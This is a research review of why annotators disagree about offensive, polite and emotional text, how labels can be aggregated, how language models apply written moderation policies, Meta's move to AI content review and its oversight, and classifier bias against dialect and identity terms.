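Annotators can disagree about whether a sentence is offensive for different reasons, which an agreement score doesn't distinguish. Suppose five annotators split three to two over "Catch them and throw them all in prison". One of the two who marked it harmless may have imagined that "they" were convicted murderers, and the other may have clicked the wrong button. Or both may have understood it as the majority did but had a higher threshold for calling something offensive.

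The final labels alone are not enough to determine why annotators disagree. Asking an annotator the same question more than once can reveal inconsistency, and recording who gave each answer can reveal that one annotator is stricter than the rest. Even with this information, researchers can't always tell whether an annotator applied a personal standard or understood the instructions differently.

### Offensiveness, politeness and emotion compared

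No study has sorted disagreements about all three constructs with the same method, so any comparison is tentative. Disagreements about offensiveness seem to come mainly from lasting differences in annotators' standards. The Arabic annotators were too consistent for carelessness to explain most of their disagreement, and Sandri's linguist attributed two-thirds of the disagreements to subjectivity. Many of HateXplain's disagreements over "hateful" and "offensive" also fit this explanation. But vague definitions leave room for personal standards, so the two causes are hard to separate.

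For politeness, missing information about the relationship is probably more important. In Brown and Levinson's theory, politeness depends on power, social distance and the size of the request, and annotators often know none of these. Pei and Jurgens asked people to imagine an email from a colleague, so one person may have pictured a friend and another a manager. Agreement was higher for politeness than for offensiveness, but not necessarily because politeness is easier to judge. The emails included versions that other participants had rewritten to be more polite, and a wider range of texts tends to raise alpha.

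Annotators appear to disagree about emotion mainly because the categories overlap and information about what happened is missing. They also differ in how many emotions they are willing to assign. Some disagreement comes from asking them to choose between compatible labels. Anger and annoyance can both be reasonable labels for "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother", whereas an annotator can't label the sentence both offensive and not offensive.

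## What a label should stand for when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree because their standards differ, weeding out careless answers won't leave a single correct label. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide what the label should stand for. Suppose again that three of five annotators call "Catch them and throw them all in prison" offensive. There are at least six ways to label it:

| What the label stands for | Label for the prison comment |
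| --- | --- |
| A written rule, correctly applied | Depends on the rule, for instance on whether it requires a clear target |
| The majority's view | Offensive |
| The spread of views | 0.6 |
| Each annotator's view | Three separate "offensive" labels and two "not offensive" |
| The view of the people targeted | Unknown until someone works out who "they" are |
| The view of a chosen jury | Depends on who is on the jury |

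### A written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own opinions, so the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write down one standard in detail and ask annotators to apply it, whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive labels suit research on beliefs about hate speech, and prescriptive labels suit a company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy. Most dataset builders don't explicitly choose either approach, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels neither capture a range of opinions nor follow one rule.

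To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not hateful:

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
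| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's agreement is lower than it looks, because a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The control group did no better, so asking about "criteria" had little effect without detailed guidelines. Many hate speech datasets come with only a short definition, so their labels may be closer to survey responses than their builders intended.

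High agreement shows that annotators applied the same standard, but the standard may be bad. A company could reach a kappa of 0.78 with a rule that most of its users would reject. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the rule may disregard minority views, especially if marginalised people have no part in writing it. They reply that people can at least read a written rule and object to it. No rule covers every case, though, so annotators still have to judge some texts for themselves.

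### The majority's view

Majority voting is easy to apply and corrects some mistakes by individual annotators. If the annotators resemble the users, removing what most annotators find offensive should also satisfy more users than leaving it up.

However, the same people can be outvoted repeatedly. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared annotators' own answers with the majority labels. For disgust in GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. This is probably partly because disgust is rare, and a few differing answers can lower kappa a lot when a label is rare. In a dataset of texts labelled as positive or negative, the average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap is statistically significant but small compared with the standard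 deviation within each group, which was about 0.26.

Majority labels can also contradict each other. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) describe two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second group don't, the posts get opposite labels. A model then learns from contradictory examples, even if every annotator was consistent.

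### The spread of views

A soft label keeps the vote share, so the prison comment's label is 0.6. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. A common choice is cross-entropy. For a label y and a score p, where ln is the natural logarithm, it is:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The majority label for the prison comment is y = 1, and the soft label is y = 0.6:

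| Model's score | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so training pushes the score toward 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 0.6. A platform that removes everything scoring above 0.5 would remove the comment using either model. If the threshold were 0.8, it would still remove the comment using a model that had learned to score it 0.99, but not using one that had learned to score it 0.6.

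Majority labels exaggerate consensus, but usually by less in practice than a single example suggests, because a model learns from many similar comments. Suppose a model can't tell apart a large set of comments, each of which 60% of all potential annotators would call offensive. As in the earlier calculation, five-person majorities would call 68% of them offensive, so a model trained on majority labels would do best with a score of 0.68. The best score with soft labels is 0.60, so both models would leave the comments up at a threshold of 0.8. If 75% of annotators would call each comment offensive, the best scores are 0.90 with majority labels and 0.75 with soft labels, and only the majority-label model would remove the comments.

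Soft labels have also had modest effects in experiments. In a master's thesis on hate speech, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, Van Raalte (2024) found that soft labels reduced bias against demographic groups on two measures but did not improve overall performance. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models to detect sexism, using majority labels, soft labels and separate labels for each annotator. Average macro-F1 was about 0.75 with each type of label. The predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by 25 percentage points on average with majority labels and by 24 with soft labels.

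That small average gain combines two opposite effects. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. This pattern would fit models that had mostly become less confident about everything.

A handful of annotators gives a poor estimate of the spread of views. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, only about a third of five-person groups would split three to two in favour of "offensive", and in about one group in eleven, at most one person would call it offensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. They cite a study that had 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts.

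A soft label also doesn't record who objected. A score of 0.6 could mean that people of every background were divided, or that everyone in one group objected and hardly anyone else did.

### Each annotator's view

Another option is to predict each annotator's answer separately and combine the predictions only when a decision is needed. Davani and colleagues did this with a BERT model that had one shared core and a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from Gab, which 18 annotators labelled for hate speech. The model's combined predictions matched the majority label with an F1 of 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels. Training took only about 9% longer.

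The F1 gain came from fewer false positives. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%, so the new model missed more hate speech. For example, all the annotators labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" hateful, but only 44% of the model's simulated annotators did.

The benefit has been inconsistent. On GoEmotions, the method beat majority labels for only two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues excluded raters with 1,000 labels or fewer, it beat them for four, but the ranges of scores still overlapped. More recently, Muhumuza and colleagues, using HateXplain, and Bazaid and Zubiaga, using Arabic data, found no clear improvement in predicting the majority label.

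Scarce data is one likely reason, since a model can't learn much about someone who labelled only 50 posts. Grouping annotators who tend to agree could help, because each group has more labels to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models of such groups outperformed both majority labels and models of individual annotators, and used less computing power than the individual models.

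*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition that tested how well current systems can predict annotators' answers. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference. One task was to predict the spread of answers, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

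The organisers no longer scored the spread with cross-entropy, because research had shown that it behaves counterintuitively as a measure. For example, a perfect prediction of the three-to-two split on the prison comment has a loss of 0.67, while a perfect prediction of a unanimous vote has a loss of 0, so even a perfect system would score worse on a more divisive dataset. For the irony data, the organisers instead used Manhattan distance, which is 0 for any perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no label, it is twice the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

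The three best teams all predicted individual annotators' answers first and then combined them into a distribution. The team that came second showed a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The winning team, Opt-ICL, found that such examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference.

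The irony dataset is probably the closest of the four to offensive language, since its annotators judged replies on Twitter and Reddit. Opt-ICL's predictions of the share of "ironic" votes were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave the same prediction every time. It got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team clearly beat that guess. The competition tested systems only on annotators whose earlier answers they had seen, so it doesn't show how well they would predict the reactions of a platform's users.

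### Finding the disputed comments

Even if these methods don't improve the final decision, they might identify posts that a person should review. Davani and colleagues measured how much their simulated annotators disagreed about each post, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The average was 0.049 when the combined prediction was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. They suggest sending posts with high disagreement to a moderator.

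Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) report less encouraging results in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. They tried to predict from the text alone how much annotators' ratings would vary. The best correlations between predicted and actual variation were 0.31 for toxicity, 0.39 for offensive language and 0.45 for hate speech. The hate speech texts had about 11 ratings each, versus four or five in the other datasets, so the higher correlation may simply reflect a more reliable measure of disagreement.

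The models had most trouble with texts that split annotators into two opposing groups. Zhang and Çöltekin measured such splits with an index that reaches 1 when half the annotators choose the lowest ratings and half the highest. For texts with an index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. One divisive text in their data criticises men who call their girlfriends "bitches". Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, perhaps because of the quoted word.

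In the Arabic study, the best model ranked a disputed comment above a unanimous one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple word-count model on the same comments and 50% for guessing. A platform that relied on such predictions to choose posts for review would miss many disputed ones.

### The view of the people targeted

Some researchers give more weight to the labels of people a comment attacks, because they bear the harm and may recognise hostility that others miss. A member of the targeted religion may see more quickly than an outsider that "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" is an attack. Röttger and colleagues cite one project in which women journalists labelled harassment directed at them, and another that recruited feminist activists. Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities discussed drew on their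 own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. On an ordinary crowdwork platform, such annotators would be rare and usually outvoted.

But the people a comment is about may want to suppress it. If the nurses could decide whether "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" is offensive, they could remove a complaint about their own conduct. Restricting the principle to protected groups avoids this problem, but someone still has to identify the target, which is impossible for the prison comment without its context. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so a few of them can't speak for everyone.

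### A chosen jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator of a classifier decide whose views count. The method works in four steps:

1. The operator fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for instance six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The composition can vary with the topic of the comment.
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment, based on the annotator's past ratings and demographic information.
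3. The software draws many juries at random that fit the specification, and averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. The median of these averages is the verdict. The software also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on ratings of 107,620 comments from the survey by Kumar and colleagues, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They then tested whether it could predict individual ratings of new comments:

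| Information about the annotator | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| None, so everyone gets the same prediction | 0.90 |
| Demographic groups only | 0.81 |
| Demographic groups and the annotator's own ratings | 0.61 |

Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so a system that assigned one opinion to all women or all Black people would be wrong about many of them. Jury learning partly avoids this error by modelling individuals and showing where each juror stands within the group. However, the operator still fills the jury's seats by group, and a reader who sees only the verdict could easily mistake it for the group's opinion.

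The researchers then asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original data. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, and the reversals tended to involve divisive comments. The choice of jury clearly matters, but the study had no independent way to judge whether the new decisions were better.

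An operator could also choose jurors to get a desired result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone try alternatives. Calling the system a jury may give it more authority than it deserves, since its jurors never read the comment or discuss it with each other.

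### Mistakes and dissent

All of these approaches except the written rule treat annotators' answers as opinions, but some answers are mistakes. One misplaced click could change the prison comment's soft label from 0.6 to 0.4 and its majority label from "offensive" to "not offensive". Voting corrects only some of these mistakes. When annotators in the Arabic study judged 96 comments a second time, the majority label changed for 4.2% of them.

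When annotators apply a written rule, every disagreement is a reason to check the annotator's answer or clarify the rule, but when they give their own opinions, a mistake and a minority view can look the same. Asking annotators the same question more than once and including hidden test comments can help tell them apart. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority is riskier. Davani and colleagues warn that reducing these annotators' influence could marginalise minority views even more than majority voting does.

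### Making one decision

Soft labels can help a platform choose how large a majority must object before it removes a comment. If a model predicts vote shares accurately, a threshold of 0.5 removes comments that most people would object to, while 0.8 requires four out of five to object. With majority labels, the builder has already fixed the rule at a simple majority. Raising the threshold then requires more certainty that a majority would object, rather than a larger majority.

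A written rule still seems the best basis for removing posts, because users can read it before they post and appeal to it afterwards, whereas they can't easily predict whether four out of five strangers would object. Surveys of opinion are more useful earlier, when a platform is deciding what the rule should be and wants to know which groups would disagree with it. They also suit tools that let users filter their own feeds, where people with different standards don't have to accept the same decision.

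### Keeping the individual answers

Other researchers can choose between most of these approaches only if the dataset's builders publish each annotator's answers. They can calculate a majority label or a soft label from those answers, but can't recover the answers from a majority label. Vote counts, which Davidson's team published, are enough for soft labels but don't show whether the same person was outvoted every time. Even individual answers don't show how annotators would have applied a rule they weren't given.

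Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset builders to release individual answers, preferably anonymized, and to document how they recruited annotators and assigned texts to them. They also recommend including demographic information where this is responsible. Without this information, which HateXplain lacks, nobody can assemble a jury. Builders would also need enough answers from each person. In GoEmotions, 29 of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 1,000 of the training comments, and six of them fewer than 100.

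More detail about annotators makes them easier to identify, especially in a small group. Someone could combine an annotator's age, race and sexual orientation with other records to learn how that person judged hundreds of hateful posts. Gordon and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to warn annotators of this risk when collecting new data.

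## Language models that apply written definitions

A conventional classifier is trained on texts that annotators have labelled, without the written rule it is supposed to enforce. With a large language model, a platform can put the policy into the prompt, together with the post and a question such as "Does this post break the policy?" The model answers without further training. This resembles prescriptive annotation, with a model in place of the annotator.

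### Changing one clause

A made-up policy shows how much can depend on a single sentence:

> Remove offensive posts. A post is offensive if it contains a swear word or a direct insult. Criticism of ideas and institutions is allowed.

The platform then replaces the middle sentence with "A post is offensive if it demeans people or says they do not belong, however politely." For a literal-minded reader, both verdicts flip:

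| Sentence | Original clause | New clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "That was bloody brilliant" | Remove | Keep |
| "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" | Keep | Remove |

When a platform changes a written rule, a language model can apply the new version to the next post, whereas the platform would have to relabel its examples and retrain a trained classifier. The platform can also prompt the language model to identify which clause a post broke and pass the answer on to the writer or a moderator.

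However, the original clause doesn't specify whether "bloody" is a swear word, or whether telling believers that they don't belong is a direct insult. The model fills these gaps with interpretations it learned in training, which nobody at the platform chose. Asking the model for its reasons only partly reveals these interpretations, because it can write a plausible explanation for a verdict that depended on something else.

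### Accuracy against human labels

The most useful recent test is by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They gave models Bluesky's policy and 4,000 of its posts, which members of the team had labelled by hand. These are the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
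| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The paper probably overstates the gap when it describes Gemini's F1 as nearly three times Bluesky's. The annotators found 27 unsafe posts in the sample, and Bluesky had labelled six posts. The recall figures in the table fit only 24 unsafe posts, three of them labelled by Bluesky, so the three missing posts seem to be ones Bluesky had labelled. If all six were counted, Bluesky's F1 would be about 0.36, still well below Gemini's.

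With so few unsafe posts, the differences in recall between the models amount to one or two posts. The differences in precision are larger. The scores imply about 13 false alarms for Gemini and 31 for GPT-5.6.

The models also did well on 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had acted on. The annotators judged 35% of these posts unsafe, and Gemini found 87% of the unsafe ones with a precision of 80%. None of the four models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, but these accounts rarely post the banter and swearing that lead to errors elsewhere.

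These scores combine everything Bluesky's policy covers, and six of its nine main labels concern sexual content, graphic images or self-harm. The scores therefore don't measure how well the models recognise rudeness or intolerance. The models also classified each post without its thread, which matters most for the rudeness and intolerance labels.

### More policy, fewer flags

Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest version (242 words) only named and described the labels. The full version (3,014 words) added the platform's principles, detailed rules and exceptions. With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%.

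A model can flag less without applying the policy better. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat reclaimed slurs, found that ShieldGemma, a moderation model, improved when given a policy. But the policy lowered its scores for harmful and harmless uses alike, much as raising the threshold for flagging would, and didn't help it tell them apart.

Some models hardly respond to a policy. *Policy Over Purpose* describes Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two other moderation models, as impossible to steer. In the Bluesky test, the newer Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, designed to work with different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts. Specialised training for safety can evidently make a model worse at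 following someone else's rules.

A platform can also show the model past decisions instead of rules. With ten typical examples for each label, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. But examples slowed Gemma 4 from about 49 posts a minute to 10. Choosing the examples most similar to the post being classified made results worse, partly because the models then flagged too many posts as rude.

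Cost still limits the use of these models. Running Gemini 3.5 with written instructions on the 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, or roughly a cent per post. That is cheap compared with a human reviewer but expensive for a platform with billions of posts, which would probably need a cheaper filter to choose which posts the model reads.

### Sensitivity to wording

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected characteristics, or a statement that hate can be implicit. They then built new definitions by adding or removing one element at a time, keeping the other wording fixed, and gave these definitions to three small models.

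Some clauses in the definitions had their intended effect. Mistral-7B misjudged 35% of HateCheck's misleading harmless texts without a definition, and 23% with a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions.

No definition was best for every model. On HateCheck, Flan-T5's macro-F1 rose from 72 without a definition to 76 with the best one. Llama-3-8B scored highest without a definition, at 85, and fell to 77 with HateCheck's own definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama's training data included HateCheck, in which case the high score would reflect memorization more than understanding.

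The wording of a definition affected scores even when its content didn't change. For a dataset of real social media posts, the dataset's original definition and the team's basic one contained the same elements, but Llama scored 74 with the first and 71 with the second. These models are small and now old, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. In the Bluesky test, 95% to 96% of a model's answers stayed the same when the researchers added or removed whole parts of the policy, but they didn't test paraphrases of the same clause.

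### One policy, several readings

Different models can apply the same written definitions differently. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label, even for posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where models agreed least (chance-corrected agreement of 0.78). Their disagreements followed a pattern, with Gemma labelling some posts "rude" that Qwen labelled safe. When asked to cite the policy, Gemma tended to quote the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions. Gemma labelled one vulgar insult to Christ and the reader "intolerance", focusing on the religious target, while Qwen labelled it "rude", focusing on the language.

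Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.27). When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Both decisions seem defensible, so a better model wouldn't necessarily resolve these disagreements.

The differences are greater when no policy is given. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) deliberately gave seven moderation systems no definition of hate speech, to test what each one classified as hateful. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with stock phrases. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation endpoint to 0.94 with Mistral's. These gaps are partly due to differences in the systems' scoring scales.

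The systems differed more clearly on slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's endpoint treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment, according to Annenberg, the school where Fasching and Lelkes work. Newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested, but when a policy doesn't mention slurs, the result still depends on the model.

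Instructions outside the policy can also change how a model labels posts. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models personas with different political views. On a dataset of abusive posts, agreement between Llama-3.1-70B's labels under different personas averaged a kappa of 0.56 for personas with similar views and 0.39 for those with opposing views. A platform is unlikely to give its moderation model a political persona, but the result shows how much the task leaves to interpretation.

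### Can a model predict disagreement?

A model that can't settle a disagreement about a label might still predict it, so that a moderator can take over. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech from Gab, emotions from GoEmotions and ratings of chatbot answers. The models had to estimate what share of annotators would choose a label.

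Researchers can get such an estimate by asking the model for the share directly, or by asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. On texts that annotators had disagreed on, the direct question gave the better estimate in 98% of comparisons. This makes sense because repeating the question measures the model's consistency rather than agreement among people. If a model calls the prison comment offensive all ten times, the count gives 100%, even if two in five annotators would disagree.

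Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary language models with DeepSeek-R1 models, whose developers trained them to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems with a single solution. The reasoning models gave the better estimate in only 18% of comparisons on the divisive texts, but in 62% on randomly chosen texts. Their weakness was therefore specific to the texts where a warning would be most useful. Ordinary models usually improved when they had to think step by step before answering, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. The likelier cause is training that rewards one right answer. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the results show how often one method gave the better estimate, but not how much better it was.

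### Meta's change of reviewers

The largest known move to language models is at Meta, which announced in March that it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these systems use large language models. Meta said they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they detected twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's other examples were scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. None concerned hate speech or harassment, where it is harder to decide what breaks the rules.

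In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta was quickly moving content review to AI. According to the summary in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), AI handled 50% of content review and would handle 90% by the end of the year. The headline overstates this, since the figures are shares of review work, not of staff. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that the 90% applies only to certain types of content. Insiders said that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that this was the motive and cited quality instead.

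Meta's main evidence comes from tests in which its new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both percentages are relative to the reviewers' results. If reviewers were wrong in 9 of every 100 removals, which is close to the overall rate Meta reports for Facebook, the systems would be wrong in about 8.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much less favourable account that Meta's employees gave the Guardian in November. They said the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its test results.

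Both accounts could be true. An average can improve because software gets better at spotting scams in English, even as its decisions about sarcasm in a less widely spoken language get worse. Employees also hear mostly about the failures, so their account is poor evidence of how common failures are. Separate results for each language and type of violation would help settle the question.

### What counts as a mistake?

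According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company measures its systems' mistakes by comparing their decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". This is reasonable for scams, because a shop is either fake or not, and an expert is more likely to find out which. For a rule against rude posts, a "mistake" may only mean that the system's threshold for rudeness differs from the experts'.

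The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers share a habit with the experts who grade the results, such as treating British swearing as hostile, the models can learn the habit and the experts will mark the resulting decisions as correct. The error rate would then fall as the models got better at imitating Meta's reviewers, even if they applied the written rule incorrectly.

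Counting successful appeals misses mistakes that nobody appealed, and a survey of users would measure their opinions rather than whether posts break the rule. The most informative test of a vague rule may be to have several experts judge each post independently. If they split three to two, the platform could record a gap in the policy instead of a mistake by the model.

The choice of model also matters. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta has said that its Community Standards aren't changing, but if the two models differ as Gemma and Qwen do, some posts could get a different verdict under the same rules. Users might not notice, just as Perspective's users didn't when Jigsaw retrained it.

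### Who has to answer for errors

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, cautiously supported the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. They also asked for regular audits, independent oversight and publication of the test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

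The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an inquiry the Board opened on 1 October. The inquiry covers how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders can audit the systems. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it can examine more than academic researchers can. But the inquiry will produce non-binding guidance for the industry, and confidentiality could limit how much of the evidence the public sees.

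In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) no longer expect it to be temporary. The EFF now demands that accountability keep pace with automation.

In the European Union, some of that accountability is already law. The Digital Services Act places these duties on the platform, whichever company's model it uses:

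- **Error rates.** Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest ones report twice a year and must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.
- **Reasons.** A user whose post a platform removes or restricts must get a specific explanation, including the rule involved and whether the platform used automated means.
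- **Appeals.** Users can complain to the platform free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. Software alone may not decide. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body.

The breakdown by language could help test the employees' complaint about languages other than English, at least within Europe. But the Act doesn't define an error, so a platform can report agreement with its own reviewers. Meta's precision figure for Facebook also covers decisions by people, so it doesn't measure how well the language models perform.

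Language models make it easier to give reasons, because they can name a rule for every decision. But Gemma and Qwen could each cite Bluesky's policy for opposite verdicts, so a cited rule doesn't prove that the decision was right. The user may still need a person to reconsider it. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against losing an account, but its March announcement doesn't cover appeals over a single deleted post. EU law requires human supervision of those appeals too.

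## Harmless speech wrongly flagged

Classifiers are more likely to flag a harmless post if it names a minority, uses African American English, reclaims a slur or quotes hate speech to condemn it. People who write such posts therefore need appeals more than others do. The four kinds of error have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Identity words that occur mostly in attacks

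Jigsaw's researchers noticed that their toxicity model gave "I am a gay man" a high score and traced the problem to its training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 9.6%, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3% / 0.5%), so a model that treated the word itself as toxic would usually have been right.

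The team then put identity terms into templates such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything", producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. The sum would be zero if the model flagged harmless sentences about every identity equally often.

Adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words in harmless ways to the training data reduced this sum by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it. The definition, annotators and model design stayed the same, so the choice of training texts must have caused part of the bias, though most of the gap remained.

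*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) retested several detectors on texts written by language models, and Perspective still flagged harmless texts about gay people. Among the texts about gay people, it correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". Real posts would contain a different mix of hateful and harmless texts, but Jigsaw had described the same mistake years earlier.

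Other companies' products make the same mistake. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues report a 2024 audit of five commercial services. When they replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise identical sentences, terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. The team also found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral words for minorities were labeled hate speech, so a model trained on that dataset could learn the same association as Jigsaw's.

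Current language models still react to identity words, but apparently much less. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent ones on hateful sentences that differed only in the group named. Changing the group reversed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the sentence templates, depending on the model. The errors were hateful sentences that the models failed to flag, so they don't show how often the models flag harmless ones.

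### Dialect read as rudeness

African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans speak, though not in every situation. "I saw his ass yesterday" is neutral in this dialect, but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) use this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* to introduce their study of two widely used Twitter datasets.

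They trained a classifier on each dataset and used software to estimate the dialect of the test tweets from their vocabulary. They then counted how often each classifier gave a label to tweets that annotators had not given that label:

| Training data | Wrongly assigned label | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
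| A dataset of about 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

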